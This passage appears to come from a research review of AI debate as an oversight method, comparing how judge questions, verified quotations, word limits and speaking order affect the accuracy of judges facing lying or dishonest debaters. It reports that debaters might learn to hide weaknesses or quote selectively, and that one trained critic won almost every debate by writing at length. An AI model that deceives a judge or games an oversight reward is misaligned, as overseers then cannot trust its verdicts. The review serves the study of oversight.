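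Calibration gives a more favourable result. GPT-4-Turbo was better calibrated when it judged debates in which people had asked questions. Khan and colleagues think this was probably because it could read what the people wrote. A question can reveal which answer the person favours, so the improvement may come from seeing that person's opinion rather than from better arguments.

In consultancy, longer sessions with more questions made model judges more accurate. The judges became less willing to believe both truthful and lying consultants. Since accuracy depends on how much more the judges believe truthful consultants than lying ones, the lying consultants must have lost more credibility.

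Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found what looks like the reverse. Consultancies with questions had a much lower agent score difference than a single argument without questions. The choice of metric can't explain this disagreement, because in consultancy their version of the score makes the same comparison as ordinary accuracy.

The studies' designs explain it better. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, while Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared two protocols with different instructions. The judges also started with different knowledge. A judge who has never seen a story has to ask questions to get evidence, but one who can read a mathematics problem usually favours the right answer already, so talking to a persuasive liar can reduce that judge's accuracy more.

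Later experimenters have mostly left judges' questions out of debate. Kenton and colleagues omitted them in 2024 because of the earlier results, and Elasky and colleagues did so after a pilot found no significant effect on accuracy. This is reasonable if the aim is accurate verdicts with current debaters, but it leaves open whether questions would help after training, when debaters might learn to hide weaknesses that a judge could ask about. In the experiment with human judges, debaters ignoring questions contributed to only 5% of wrong debate verdicts.

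### Verified quotations

When Khan and colleagues tested arguments and quotations separately and together, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. The order was the same in consultancy. The main experiments still used arguments and quotations together because that format is more natural for people to read.

This is evidence about the accuracy of today's verdicts. Because the debates were self-play, it also suggests that quotations make the truth easier to defend than a falsehood. A debater's overall Elo rating might not reflect this benefit. If quotations raise the honest side's win rate from 65% to 80% for every debater, each debater's extra wins when defending the truth are offset by extra losses when defending a falsehood. The overall ratings stay the same, while the truth advantage rises from about 108 points to 241.

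The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of verification because the arguments-only version lacked both the quotations and the marks that showed the judge which ones were genuine. A direct test would give the judge the same quotations with and without the marks. The marks may help less than expected, since model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

Checking the quoted words also doesn't supply missing evidence, the main cause of people's wrong verdicts in consultancy. An opponent can supply the missing passages, but some true answers are hard to support with quotations, which contributed to 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates. Quotations alone might therefore work badly on questions whose answers depend on a story's overall meaning.

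These results don't show what would happen in training, where debaters might become better at selective quotation. Invented quotations are easier to prevent than selective ones. In the 2026 experiment, a program could have checked the critic's invented quotations from the proposer's solution against the transcript, as Khan and colleagues' program checked quotations against the story.

### Word limits

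Model judges gave debaters higher Elo ratings for longer arguments, but their accuracy in self-play debates would stay the same if length helped true and false arguments equally.

Khan and colleagues also varied argument length for human judges, using either 80–110 or 300–350 words. Accuracy in debates without questions stayed between 86% and 92% across this and the other human experiments in the series, so there is no sign that length had a large effect. In an earlier survey of 16 judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. These preferences may be a good reason to allow longer arguments, but they are not evidence that longer arguments help judges find the truth more often.

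Word limits also help control for argument length. When Khan and colleagues let debaters revise their drafts after criticism, the revised arguments won more often but were much longer, so it was unclear whether they were better.

In training, a word limit can decide whether the protocol works. Without one, the critic in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues soon won almost every debate by writing at length. They then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for critiques and replies, but not for the proposer's solutions, with a penalty proportional to the excess. Training went similarly under all three limits, and the proposers reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

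Each limit had only one run, so small differences between limits could easily have gone unnoticed. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a critic with so few words may be unable to explain a subtle error clearly, and none of the reported metrics isolates this problem. An experimenter could measure it by recording how often critics that have found a genuine error convince the judge under each limit.

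Length was a much smaller problem in the earlier experiments because those debaters did not learn from the verdicts. The 2026 results are therefore evidence that word limits help when debate is used for training, but we can infer little from them about whether shorter arguments lead to better verdicts today.

### Speaking order

In a three-round debate with simultaneous arguments, each debater can answer only its opponent's arguments from the first two rounds. If the debaters take turns, the second speaker goes last and can answer the arguments from all three rounds, while the first can still answer only those from the first two.

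Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in judge accuracy between debates where the debaters took turns and debates where they argued simultaneously. But in debates on moral and other subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that taking turns gave the second speaker a significant advantage in win rate.

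Both results could be true of the same judge. Suppose the honest debater wins 80% of simultaneous debates. When the debaters take turns, it wins 90% if it speaks second and 70% if it speaks first. If each order is equally common, accuracy is still 80%. But the second speaker wins 90% of debates when it is honest and 30% when it is dishonest, for an average of 60%. This advantage doesn't change accuracy because speaking second helps the honest debater in half the debates and the dishonest debater in the other half.

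The experiments differed in other ways. Subjective questions have no known correct answers, so a judge may find it easier to side with whoever spoke last. Carro and colleagues could correct for the judge's position bias in simultaneous debates by swapping the order of the arguments, but they couldn't do this when debaters took turns, because a reply would have appeared before the argument it answered.

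How debaters got their positions may also have mattered. In the turn-based debates, one model chose its position with the imaginary hostile judge in mind, and the other had to defend the opposite position. If the model that chose also spoke first, a poor choice of position could look like an advantage to speaking second.

An experimenter can balance speaking order when two debaters defend competing answers. This is harder in a debate between a proposer and a critic, because the critic can't respond until there is a solution to criticise. Any advantage from speaking last then biases the judge towards either accepting or rejecting solutions. If the critic speaks last, the judge will tend to reject more solutions, including correct ones.

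Wells and colleagues saw this pattern in training and attribute it both to the critic speaking last and to the lack of reward for an honest critic. The critic spoke last in both of their debate formats, so their experiment cannot separate these causes. The critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main 2026 experiment, yet the judge's Matthews coefficient stayed stable for much longer. That experiment used more capable models and a word limit, either of which may have made the critic's last word less damaging.

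The 2024 accuracy result is evidence about today's verdicts when speaking order is balanced. The win rates on subjective questions measure persuasion, so they cannot show whether speaking order makes arguing for the truth more or less rewarding. The results from Wells and colleagues are relevant to training.

### Results by feature and metric

| Feature | Metric | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
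| Extra rounds | Judge accuracy | Khan and colleagues | No gain; weaker judges got worse |
| Extra rounds | Judge accuracy | Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | No significant change |
| Rebuttals | Macro-F1 | Elasky and colleagues | No detectable change |
| Rebuttal by the proposer | Matthews coefficient and proposer accuracy in training | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Both higher with a weakened judge; no advantage with the ordinary judge |
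| Rebuttal by the proposer | Proposer accuracy with best-of-N | Arcadia Alignment | Higher on programming and puzzles, lower on formal proofs |
| Judge questions in debate | Judge accuracy | Khan and colleagues | No change for people, lower for models |
| Judge questions in consultancy | Agent score difference | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Much lower than for one argument without questions, but the instructions also differed |
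| Quotations | Judge accuracy | Khan and colleagues | Highest with quotations only, lowest with arguments only |
| Longer arguments | Elo rating | Khan and colleagues | Higher |
| Word limit on the critic | Critic's win rate in training | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Close to 100% without a limit; limits restored the balance |
| Taking turns | Judge accuracy | Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | No significant change |
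| Taking turns | Win rate | Carro and colleagues | Second speaker favoured |
| Critic speaks last | Judge accuracy in training | Wells and colleagues | Fell as the judge rejected more right answers; no comparison with another order |
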